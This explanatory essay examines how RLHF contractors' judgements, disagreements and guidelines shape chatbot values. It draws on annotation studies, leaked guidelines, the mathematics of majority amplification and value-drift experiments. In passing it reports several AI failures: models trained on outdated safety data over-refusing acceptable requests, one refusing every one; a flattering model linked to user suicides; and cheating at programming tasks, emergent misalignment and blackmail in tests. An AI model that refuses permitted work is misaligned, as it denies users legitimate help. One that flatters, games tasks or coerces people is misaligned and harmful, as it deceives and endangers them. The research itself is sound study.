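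Anthropic's filtering also removed close calls. Workers could record how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but on an ethical question it also removes the judgments of people who are torn. If a worker finds the sister's case hard and marks only a slight preference, her comparison is dropped, leaving those of workers who are sure that family comes first.

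The wording of the question also determines whose judgement the contractor supplies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" and with questions that address the contractor as a representative of the community. For the same text, a contractor might think that the policy calls for neutrality, that most people would warn the sister, and that a chatbot ought to tell the user to report her. In borderline cases, InstructGPT's contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Their answers would reflect their own preferences as customers, a position the sister isn't in.

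### Measuring how much room contractors have

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure this room for judgement. They call it *alignment discretion*, the latitude that people or models have when they decide which answer is better. They took the idea from law. Judges also have to weigh conflicting principles, but legal systems have ways to review and correct their decisions, whereas a comparison of answers comes with no reasons that anyone could review.

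They used 21 principles from an earlier project called Collective Constitutional AI, such as being as helpful as possible and never endorsing cruelty. They applied them to 2,354 pairs of answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. For every pair and every principle, OpenAI's model GPT-4o judged which answer followed the principle better, or that neither clearly did. Each pair then fell into one of three groups:

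- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours one of the answers, and no principle favours the other.
- *Conflict*: at least one principle favours each answer.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

The benefit-fraud question would probably bring two of the 21 principles into conflict. Under one, the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and rights, while under the other it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. GPT-4o might rate directing the user to the benefit office as the better fit for the first principle and suggesting a private talk as the better fit for the second. A contractor could not work out which principle should take priority, however carefully they read.

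Conflicts made up 15 to 20 percent of the pairs. The researchers then looked at the consensus pairs and calculated what they call discretion arbitrariness:

DA = (consensus pairs where the person chose against the consensus) / (all consensus pairs where the person had a preference).

DA was 28.9 percent for the human choices in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 14.4 percent for the general preference labels, 20.0 percent for labels of the more helpful answer, and 14.0 percent for labels of the safer answer. Choosing at random would give about 50 percent.

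"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for going against a consensus. A consensus may come from a single principle, when the other 20 favor neither answer, and it depends on how GPT-4o read that principle. (GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, but its own verdicts made up the consensus.) Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether an answer "rejects cruelty" can take discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes people who go against a consensus as having misread or ignored the text that should constrain them, but Anthropic had told its workers to go by their intuitions, so they had no list of 21 principles to misread. The 28.9 percent figure is better evidence that the list describes these workers' values imperfectly than that they chose without reasons.

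The results on conflicts are more useful. For any two principles, the researchers counted how often people sided with each when the two clashed. They then gave every principle a weight w, much as chess federations rate players, so that

P(people side with principle A over principle B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_A − w_B)).

If principle A's weight is one point higher than principle B's, people side with A about 73 percent of the time, and with a two-point gap, 88 percent. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights. Being helpful, obeying the user and protecting free speech came near the bottom, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm. No principle won every time. A company could use this method to find the ranking of values its contractors have given it, even if nobody wrote one down.

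The same method shows that the implied ranking of principles depends on the question asked. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking implied by the "more helpful" labels differed from the one implied by the general labels on 25.6 percent of the 210 pairs of principles, or about 54 pairs. The ranking implied by the "safer" labels differed from the general one on 32.1 percent, or about 67 pairs.

Adding rules won't necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues point out that more principles cover more cases but create more conflicts, and that making principles more specific reduces conflict but leaves more cases uncovered. A rule such as "in family matters, suggest a private talk first" would settle the question about the sister, but it wouldn't help with a question about a neighbour and could be dangerous if the relative were violent.

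### Published principles and leaked instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Publishing them is an improvement on secrecy, because users can read them and object. But contractors work from project guidelines, which outsiders rarely see. Chalkidis found that all the developers he surveyed built their objectives around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but rarely specified which should take priority when they conflict.

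Contractors may never be given a published principle to apply. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model apply written principles to questions of harm. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's later explanation that the model drew one principle at a time instead of consulting the whole list. For the question about the sister, a principle about privacy and one about illegal activity could favour different answers, so the outcome of a single comparison could depend on which principle the model drew.

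Leaked documents show some of the guidelines in use. Those that Cox obtained on Project Lily, in which contractors assess real ChatGPT conversations, include some ethical instructions. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian report on the leak, OpenAI wants contractors to train ChatGPT not to present itself as human-like or be too eager to please. The second aim is a serious one, since several lawsuits link an overly compliant earlier model, 4o, to users' suicides.

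A contractor applying the rule against flattery has to decide what counts as flattery. If a user says, "I think family comes first, don't you?" and the chatbot answers "yes," a contractor who shares that view may see honest agreement, while one who doesn't may mark the answer down for telling the user what she wants to hear.

In the replies The Insider reports, OpenAI and Anthropic discuss privacy but not how contractors should weigh one value against another. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal details before contractors see a conversation and admitted that its filter sometimes misses them. Anthropic said it also has people review real conversations, but only from users who have opted in.

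A second leak concerns the people who check contractors' work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for having a chatbot do that work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that it hires experts for their judgement, strictly prohibits such use in its contracts, and removes anyone it catches. The ban makes sense for ethical as well as technical reasons, because a contractor who asks a chatbot whether to report the sister and pastes in the reply passes off an earlier model's judgement as her own.

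IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes one of the rules for reviewers who enforce the ban: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The warning signs include repetitive phrasing, unusually fast work and heavy use of dashes. The secrecy is meant to stop cheats from adapting, but it also keeps honest contractors from correcting a mistaken suspicion. A contractor who comes under suspicion just after writing an unusual answer to a moral question may conclude that such answers are unwelcome.

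All these instructions, however carefully written, depend on contractors trying to follow them. One contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that they sometimes picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Nobody knows how common this is.

### What happens to old texts when a rule changes

Suppose the company decides six months later that a chatbot should give its honest opinion when a user asks for one directly. The neutral answers about the sister, which were correct when contractors wrote them, would now train the model to do the wrong thing. If 300 old demonstrations on such questions are neutral and 100 new ones give an opinion, a model that matched the data exactly would give an opinion about a quarter of the time.

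How hard this is to fix depends on the kind of data. A rubric is the easiest, because the company can delete the criterion that rewards neutrality and score the answers again. With demonstrations, a person has to find the neutral ones and rewrite them. Comparisons are the hardest because they don't show whether neutrality was the reason for a choice, so the company has to pay someone to judge each pair again or throw it away. Recording which version of the guidelines each contractor used would at least help the company find the affected texts.

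Mu and colleagues at OpenAI explain that safety data goes out of date when guidelines change in response to more capable models or new user habits, and that replacing it is slow and expensive. Gaps in the instructions cause similar problems. In one experiment, some contractors ranking answers to users who talked about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Fixing such a problem often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

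The researchers also trained a model using outdated safety data, and it refused too many acceptable requests. To fix this, they split the current policy into small statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", which a second model could check during training. When the policy changes, developers can edit the statements instead of replacing thousands of human judgements. Adding this check to the reward model built on outdated data cut excessive refusals by 10 percent and made the answers safer.

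New data doesn't guarantee the right result, either. OpenAI collected fresh safety data from contractors who knew the policy, had spent several months on similar work, and had detailed instructions for scoring answers from 1 to 7. The first model trained on their data refused every acceptable request in the test. The contractors had understood the policy, but the data contained too few cases where refusing an acceptable request got a low score, so training did little to discourage such refusals.

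After the researchers corrected the human data, the model trained on it still refused about 15 percent of acceptable requests, as judged by team members who did not know which model had written each answer. The model trained with the rule-based check refused 3 percent. However, the model trained on human data gave no unsafe answers in that test, while the other did so in nearly 3 percent of cases.

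The company with the new rule about honest opinions could make the same mistake. Its contractors might write hundreds of frank, thoughtful answers about sisters and benefit fraud. But if they rarely rate a neutral answer below a frank one, the reward model may still score neutral answers just as highly.

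## What happens when writers and experts disagree

Three contractors might have written three different answers about the sister's housing benefit. But companies usually pay only one person to write each demonstration, so the data doesn't show that others might have answered differently.

Comparisons and reviews can expose disagreement because two people can judge the same item. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while unscreened workers hired as a check agreed 77.3 percent of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so carelessness among contractors probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement.

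But to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so most of these disagreements never showed up in the training data.

### How companies settle a split

Suppose five contractors use a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the answer that explains how to report the sister. Three give it a 6 and two give it a 1. Training usually needs a single label, and a company has several ways to get one.

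The client can decide in advance which rating counts as correct, known as the gold answer. If the gold answer is 6, two contractors who gave a 1 get a mistake on their records and may learn to guess what the client thinks. If they do, the next batch will show more agreement even though nobody has changed their mind.

A project can settle a disagreement about an answer by going with the majority. If most reviewers approve, the answer counts as good and the objections are dropped. On sensitive topics, there may be no majority. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, examined a set of tweets that had each been rated for hate speech by five or six people on a five-point scale. For 63 percent of the tweets, no score got more than half of the votes, and the raters were unanimous on about 2 percent. In another set, rated for violence by a similar number of people per tweet,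 they were unanimous on 36 percent.

Majority voting also gives everyone an equal say, which isn't always desirable. If one of the five contractors is deaf and objects to a joke about deaf people, the other four can outvote her. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text mostly affects that group.

The five scores average 4, the same as if all five contractors had found the answer mediocre. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, originally contained only such averages.

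Finally, the company can ask a senior reviewer to decide. She may know the policy better than the contractors, and she can read their reasons if they wrote any. This works well when they disagree about what the policy means, but when they disagree about whether relatives deserve a warning, the label records her opinion instead of theirs.

### Agreement rates and Cohen's kappa

An agreement rate can look impressive just because both people accept nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 drafts:

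| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

They agree on 73 drafts. But if each had decided at random while accepting the same share of drafts, both would have accepted about 54 percent (0.74 × 0.73) and both would have rejected about 7 percent (0.26 × 0.27). They would have agreed on 61 percent without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

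κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of psychiatric diagnoses in which values from 0.60 to 0.79 counted as very good. The kappa for major depression was 0.28, which counted as questionable.

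InstructGPT's contractors agreed at almost the same raw rate as these two reviewers, but their agreement means more because less of it is expected by chance. They were choosing between answers listed in arbitrary order, so chance agreement is about 50 percent and their kappa is roughly 0.45, ignoring ties.

Neither number shows how the disagreement is distributed. A rate of 73 percent could mean that contractors are unanimous on 46 of every 100 comparisons and evenly divided on the other 54. It could also mean that on every comparison, 84 percent of them prefer one answer and 16 percent the other. The difference matters to a company because an even split calls for a policy decision, while a constant 16 percent might be either a minority with its own values or ordinary mistakes. The company would need more than two judgements per comparison to find out which it has, and ten would be enough.

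### Disagreement among doctors

Hiring experts doesn't make disagreement go away. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well models answer questions about health, and part of it checks whether doctors agree on the marking. A physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion from a rubric, then marked whether the answer met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians, and found that they split on 22.5 percent of the cases. Since the physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, chance agreement is about 65 percent and kappa only about 0.36. (This treats every case as having two graders, which was true of 94 percent.)

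Differences in how lenient the doctors were explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how much disagreement their questions caused.

Missing information had a clearer effect. For part of the data, another group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each question. Graders split on 28.0 percent of cases when the user's question left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4 percent when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 percent when nothing was. Perhaps doctors easily agree that a good answer admits what medicine doesn't know, but find it hard to agree on what to tell someone who hasn't mentioned her age or her other drugs. Still, these labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

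Mental health is closer to the ethical questions in the earlier examples. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he sometimes wishes he wouldn't wake up. One psychiatrist might want it to give him a crisis number immediately. Another might want it to ask him a question first, for fear that he would otherwise feel brushed off and close the window. Both want him to live, but they disagree about whether waiting or losing his trust is the greater risk.

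OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI called fair reliability. OpenAI didn't publish the share of answers they found desirable, which is needed to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. If the share was half, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If it was 80 percent, agreement would be little better than chance, with kappa between 0.09 and 0.28.

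OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the disagreement, since many companies don't. But it didn't explain how it settled the cases on which clinicians disagreed, and it gave no measure of agreement for the ideal answers that clinicians wrote for the project. An automated test scored the new model as 91 percent compliant with OpenAI's own guide to desired behaviour on suicide and self-harm, which doesn't mean that any two psychiatrists would approve of 91 percent of the answers.

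### Mistakes, unclear guidelines and moral differences

Suppose three contractors reject the answer that explains how to report the sister. The first clicked the wrong button. The second thought the guideline "leave the decision to the user" ruled out practical instructions. The third understood the question and the guideline, and thinks people should talk to their sisters before the authorities. The dataset shows three identical rejections, although the company should respond differently to each.

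A company can detect many mistakes by giving people the same item again a few weeks later. A contractor who rejected an answer by clicking the wrong button will probably accept it the second time. The company can also use tests that anyone paying attention would pass. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes tasks in which only one answer had anything to do with the prompt; the others might be a recipe, a joke or advice on booking a cruise. The project dropped people who failed two of these tests during training, and overall it removed more than 350 people for repeatedly failing checks on quality or performance. Unlike screening for agreement, a test like this doesn't penalise anyone for their values, because people can recognise an irrelevant answer whatever their religion or politics.

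An expert who changes an answer isn't necessarily careless. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between doctors comes from individual doctors being inconsistent.

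To find out whether unclear guidelines caused the disagreement, the company can clarify them and ask again. If the contractor who objected to practical instructions now accepts the answer, the wording was the problem. The company can test for missing facts the same way, by adding a detail such as whether the boyfriend is violent. The HealthBench result suggests that adding such details would help, but the researchers compared different questions, not the same question with and without the missing context.

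A disagreement reflects a moral difference when people know the same facts, understand the same rule and still stick to their answers for reasons they can explain. The difference should also appear in their other judgements. The contractor who wants to warn the sister will probably also prefer to speak privately with the colleague who pads his expenses. But a company can see such a pattern only if it records who made each judgement and has each person judge many items.

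Disagreements seem to reflect real differences more often than mistakes. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites research that found disagreement in more than 30 percent of the examples in two public preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of these cases to pure error. Some of the other disagreements are about how long or warm an answer should be, not about morality.

Agreement can mislead as well, because a group may share a prejudice. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show this with a simple model. Suppose two answers have quality q₁ and q₂, and only answer 1 has some feature, such as being long. Judge k has a personal bias b_k towards that feature, and prefers answer 1 with probability

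P = 1 / (1 + e^−(q₁ − q₂ + b_k)).

If every judge's bias rises by one point and q₁ falls by one point, every probability stays the same, so no number of votes can distinguish the two situations. Votes can show that one judge likes long answers more than another does, but not whether the whole group likes them too much. The same is true of moral judgements. If all forty contractors on a team prefer the answer that warns the sister, their agreement can't show whether it is the better answer or whether they all put family too far ahead of strangers.

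### What broader pools change

A larger and more varied pool makes it less likely that everyone shares the same prejudice. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, recorded the preferences of 1,500 people and who held them. For Community Alignment (2025), researchers at Meta had people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compare model answers. The figures below come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced that dataset.

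| | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judges per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Individual judgements kept | no | yes | yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

PRISM kept individual judgements, but each person wrote their own prompts, so it can't show directly how different people would judge the same answers. Community Alignment can show this, at least for the 2,582 prompts with ten or more judges. Unlike workers on most commercial projects, its judges were told to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. They also explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons, which helps to separate a moral objection from a dislike of the formatting.

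The same researchers ran a separate survey to see how people's preferences differ from what models produce. YouGov, a polling firm, recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four possible answers to each, one of which was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. For most prompts, the other three varied along one of two scales from research on world values. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from economic and physical security to self-expression. One of the three answers leaned toward each end of the scale, and the third was balanced.

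In every country, people's preferences were spread widely across both scales. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41 percent of participants had preferences within the range of those answers. Preferences differed surprisingly little between countries, so adapting a chatbot to each country wouldn't solve the problem. For example, an Italian who wants religious comfort after a death may have neighbours who would hate it.

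The 41 percent figure calls for some caution because the researchers wrote the survey with these two scales in mind, and participants may have chosen answers for other reasons, such as style. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are.

The survey does show that disagreement can be hidden before anyone votes, because contractors can choose only among the drafts in front of them. If a model writes two drafts about the sister and both suggest a private talk, everyone could agree on which is better without agreeing about whether to report her. Among sets of four answers a model generated in the usual way, on average only 15 percent included even one that leaned traditional. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, the share rose to 60 percent.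 They used this method to write answers for Community Alignment.

Broader recruitment turned out to be difficult. The project had a demographic target for each country and missed it in several ways:

- In India, 69 percent of the annotators were men.
- People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.
- Everyone needed some English, because the instructions and the written reasons were in English.
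- In the United States, about 77 percent had finished college or gone further.

The researchers selected a smaller group of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't correct for education. They also had a model write the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights. The ten-person judgements are therefore better evidence about travel plans and career advice than about the questions on which people disagree most bitterly.

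### Is it worth keeping the disagreement?

The most obvious objection is cost. Having ten people judge each of 10,000 comparisons takes 100,000 judgements instead of 10,000, and experts can charge hundreds of dollars an hour. A company could spend less by asking two people about each comparison and eight more whenever those two disagree. If the first two disagree on 27 percent of comparisons, this takes 41,600 judgements. However, two people will agree by chance on half of the questions that divide the population evenly, and the company will miss those.

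Lai and colleagues give a reason to be careful about using a model in place of the extra people. Among the four models they tested, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones when they gave a label that no human annotator had chosen. The largest had only 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so newer models may do better. To check whether they do, a company would still need several human judgements per item.

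Engineers also object that extra judgements on the same prompt are a poor way to reduce noise. With a fixed budget, it is often better to have one person judge each of 10,000 prompts than ten people judge each of 1,000, because random mistakes on different prompts tend to cancel out. This is a good argument when people want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. It fails when a minority consistently wants something else, because judgements on more prompts will only add more of the majority's view, which training can then amplify. A company can find out which case applies by collecting ten judgements on a sample of prompts and one on the rest.

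It is much cheaper for a project to keep the judgements it has already paid for. The developers of HelpSteer2 later released the five individual scores behind each average, which let researchers tell an answer that everyone found mediocre from one that some people loved and others hated. Xu and colleagues want other projects to do the same, though they admit that taking account of many views takes more money and computing.

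A harder objection is that a chatbot has to give some answer. If it were trained to reflect a three-to-two split, two users who asked the same question might get different answers, one explaining how to report the sister and the other suggesting a private warning. Many people would find that unfair, and a company would struggle to defend it. Ouyang and colleagues concede that no single model can satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

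But a company can keep a record of disagreement without making its chatbot choose between the answers at random. The chatbot could set out both options, or ask whether the user and her sister are close. Where there has to be one answer, Xu and colleagues suggest doing what courts do, which is to issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. The company could train its chatbot to explain how to report the sister and keep the two contractors' objections on file. Whoever revises the guideline later would then know that the question was contested, and why.

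## How training turns a few people's text into a model's behaviour

The answer that suggests talking to the sister first is about 50 words long, and no user may ever see it. It matters because a developer uses it to change how the model writes in general. For a prompt x and a demonstration with the words y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised fine-tuning reduces a quantity called the *loss*:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over every word of the demonstration.

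Each term measures how unexpected one word was, given the prompt and the text so far. If the model gave the contractor's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.7 to the loss. If it gave the word a probability of 0.05, the word adds about 3. (Strictly, the sum runs over tokens.)

The formula applies in the same way to every part of the contractor's answer, whatever she meant by it. That includes the advice, the sympathetic opening she wrote because the guideline required it, and "It's up to you", which she may have added out of habit. A model trained on many such answers therefore picks up their stance and tone along with their facts.

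What a contractor leaves out also affects the model, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. After "You could", the contractor wrote "tell your sister". Training on that makes "tell your sister" more likely and "report her" less likely. The effect is the same whether she left out reporting on principle or because she had reached her 100 words.

One demonstration changes little, but a habit that hundreds of contractors share can appear in a model's answers to questions very different from the ones they answered. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although these were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Bad habits can spread too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model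 misbehave broadly.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

Suppose contractors have answered thousands of questions like the one about the sister. They decline to take a side in 70 percent of their demonstrations and give an opinion in the other 30 percent. If the model declines with probability q, its average loss on that choice is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.7. After ideal fine-tuning, then, the chatbot declines 70 percent of the time.

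Next comes preference training. The contractors compare drafts, and 70 percent of their judgements favour declining. A reward model that fits these judgements scores declining higher by Δr = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started as, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. At the best trade-off, the probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), which means that

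new odds of declining = old odds × exp(Δr/β).

| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers that decline |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 99.4% |

At β = 1, the result is the same as if the company had asked two random contractors each question and kept only the cases where they agreed. At β = 0.2, it's as if the company had asked six and kept only the cases where all six agreed. This reduces the minority's answer from three in ten to about one in 160, though nobody at the company decided to reduce it.

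Companies often want training to amplify the majority's answer. If 70 percent of contractors spot an arithmetic mistake and 30 percent miss it, a chatbot that gets the sum right 99 percent of the time is better than one that gets it right 70 percent of the time. The same mathematics applies when the 30 percent hold a different moral view, so the chatbot can end up giving the majority's view almost every time.

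The calculation holds only if there are just two kinds of answer, all answers of one kind earn the same reward, the reward model reproduces the 70/30 split exactly, and training continues until it reaches the best trade-off. In practice developers stop earlier, which leaves the chatbot closer to where it started. Reward models also respond to length and warmth, which may affect the score more than whether the answer takes a side. Even without preference training, however, a chatbot can exaggerate a majority. A model with a 70/30 split in favour of declining will decline every time if it always gives its most probable answer.

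### Experiments with mixed opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this situation in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took opinion questions from American surveys and kept those on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. Then they built 11 training sets in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, on these sets and measured how often each model's answers matched each group's majority answer.

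After fine-tuning alone, the models favoured the larger group by 13 to 17 percentage points more than their training data did, averaged over the uneven mixtures from 10 to 90 percent. The maximum possible average was 25 points. These figures are based only on each model's most probable answer. When the researchers used the full probabilities, the exaggeration shrank, most of all for fine-tuning. That is roughly what the idealised case suggests, since fine-tuning should copy the proportions in the data and picking the top answer should exaggerate them. Some exaggeration remained, so picking the top answer doesn't explain all of it.

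They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Starting from balanced models and using β = 0.1, they found an exaggeration of 14 to 18 points, while the formula would predict close to 25. The effect of real training is evidently smaller than the formula predicts, but in the same direction.

On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but usually less strongly than the data did, and increasing the majority beyond 70 percent made little further difference. If most contractors suggest a private talk in cases of benefit fraud, the chatbot will probably lean the same way on a neighbour's tax evasion, though less strongly.

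Two other results give some reassurance. Training that ended in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question, exaggerated much less when GRPO followed DPO, by 8 points at most and close to zero in one case. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, as many chatbots now do, gave answers that roughly matched the proportions in the data. But another model had written the reasoning in the training examples to fit answers it was given, so this result may not apply to reasoning that a chatbot develops by trial and error.

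A company that notices a slant may find it hard to remove, depending on the training method. In the same experiments, a second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set restored equal treatment from any starting point, but DPO on a balanced set left the slant almost unchanged. Removing a strong slant with DPO took a clear majority of examples from the other side.

Earlier training also left effects that a model's ordinary answers didn't show. The researchers told models to ignore the question and pick the other party's answer. Models that leaned Democratic after both stages of training switched 14 percent of their Democratic answers, while models that started neutral and ended up Democratic switched 39 percent. A user who argued with each kind of model might therefore get different results, even if both gave the same answer at first.

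### Which stage of training sets a model's values

OpenAI made an early attempt to change a model's values with a small dataset. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on texts that reflected values chosen in advance. According to a later summary by Ouyang and colleagues, the model then kept to those values better when answering questions.

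According to *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), the project aimed to improve GPT-3's behaviour in American English, in line with US and international human rights law. The paper also argues it's critical to consider the values and experiences of the people who write such a dataset and judge the results.

The style mattered too. One set of instructions told writers on the project to make their answers "encyclopedic", with no first person, anecdotes, feelings or contractions, and encouraged them to include snippets from Wikipedia. These rules suit an article on human rights, but a chatbot that learned them thoroughly would answer the worried sister with a well-organised summary of benefit law, without acknowledging her worry.

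*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of when values change during training. The researchers trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, stopping at regular intervals to ask each one 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with the labels 92 percent of the time.

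A Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive but barely more neutral. The datasets differed in the same way, with about 72 percent of the relevant texts in WildChat neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach a view on immigration.

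Preference training on two popular public datasets changed much less. The researchers call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, because one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely. But most shifts were far smaller, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance. They differed in length, tone or style, so a contractor who picked the warmer of two neutral answers, for example, would teach the model to sound warmer.

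To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO made supportive answers on immigration 53 points more likely when support was the preferred stance, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when that was preferred. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, hardly moved the model in either direction, because its penalty kept the model close to its fine-tuned version. Lowering β allowed larger shifts with PPO, as the formula predicts, but the researchers report larger shifts at higher β with DPO, perhaps because training stopped well short of the ideal trade-off.

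These models were small, and the study deliberately leaves out the values a model acquires in pretraining, its initial training on vast amounts of text. There is some evidence from much larger models, though. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe requests and cheating at programming tasks. The team had expected them to differ, and it cautions against applying the result to other companies' models.

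So demonstrations may matter more than the attention to RLHF suggests. But this doesn't make every demonstration writer powerful. The fine-tuning data in DeepMind's comparison is the whole Gemini mixture, and we can't tell from the result how much of it people wrote.

### What audits of training data can show

If a dataset's slant predicts a model's slant, a company could check its data for problems before training. Bhatia and colleagues did this on a small scale when they measured the share of neutral texts in WildChat. They searched each dataset for texts similar in meaning to their test questions and had a model classify each text's stance. A company could do the same with its contractors' answers about families and find that, say, nine in ten recommend a private talk.

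*Value Imprint*, a 2024 study by Ike Obi and colleagues, offers a more general method. The researchers drew up a list of human values, labelled examples by hand and trained a classifier to find those values in public preference datasets. Bhatia and colleagues cite it among several audits that found little difference in values between preferred and rejected answers. Such an audit can show that a dataset hardly mentions justice, but not whether the contractors thought justice unimportant or nobody asked them about it.

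*SEAL*, another method from 2024, includes the reward model in the audit. It compares features of each text, such as harmlessness or eloquence, with the score the reward model gives it. This can reveal a failure that reading the data would miss. Contractors may have preferred the more considerate answer each time, but if those answers were also more eloquent, the reward model may have learned to reward eloquence.

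Finding the texts behind an unwanted trait doesn't guarantee that developers can remove it. In another update, the team at Google DeepMind says that filtering out fine-tuning examples with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it studied included negative emotion and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. If the same is true of moral habits, the chatbot might still recommend a private talk after developers delete every answer that recommends one, because it has learned the same attitude from texts on other subjects.

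### Contractors are one influence among several

Contractors are only one influence on a chatbot's values. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also named themselves and the customers whose prompts determined what the model practised on. They added that those customers didn't represent everyone who would use the model. For much of the project, OpenAI had admitted customers from a waitlist, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Pretraining was another influence, since it shaped the model before any contractor saw it.

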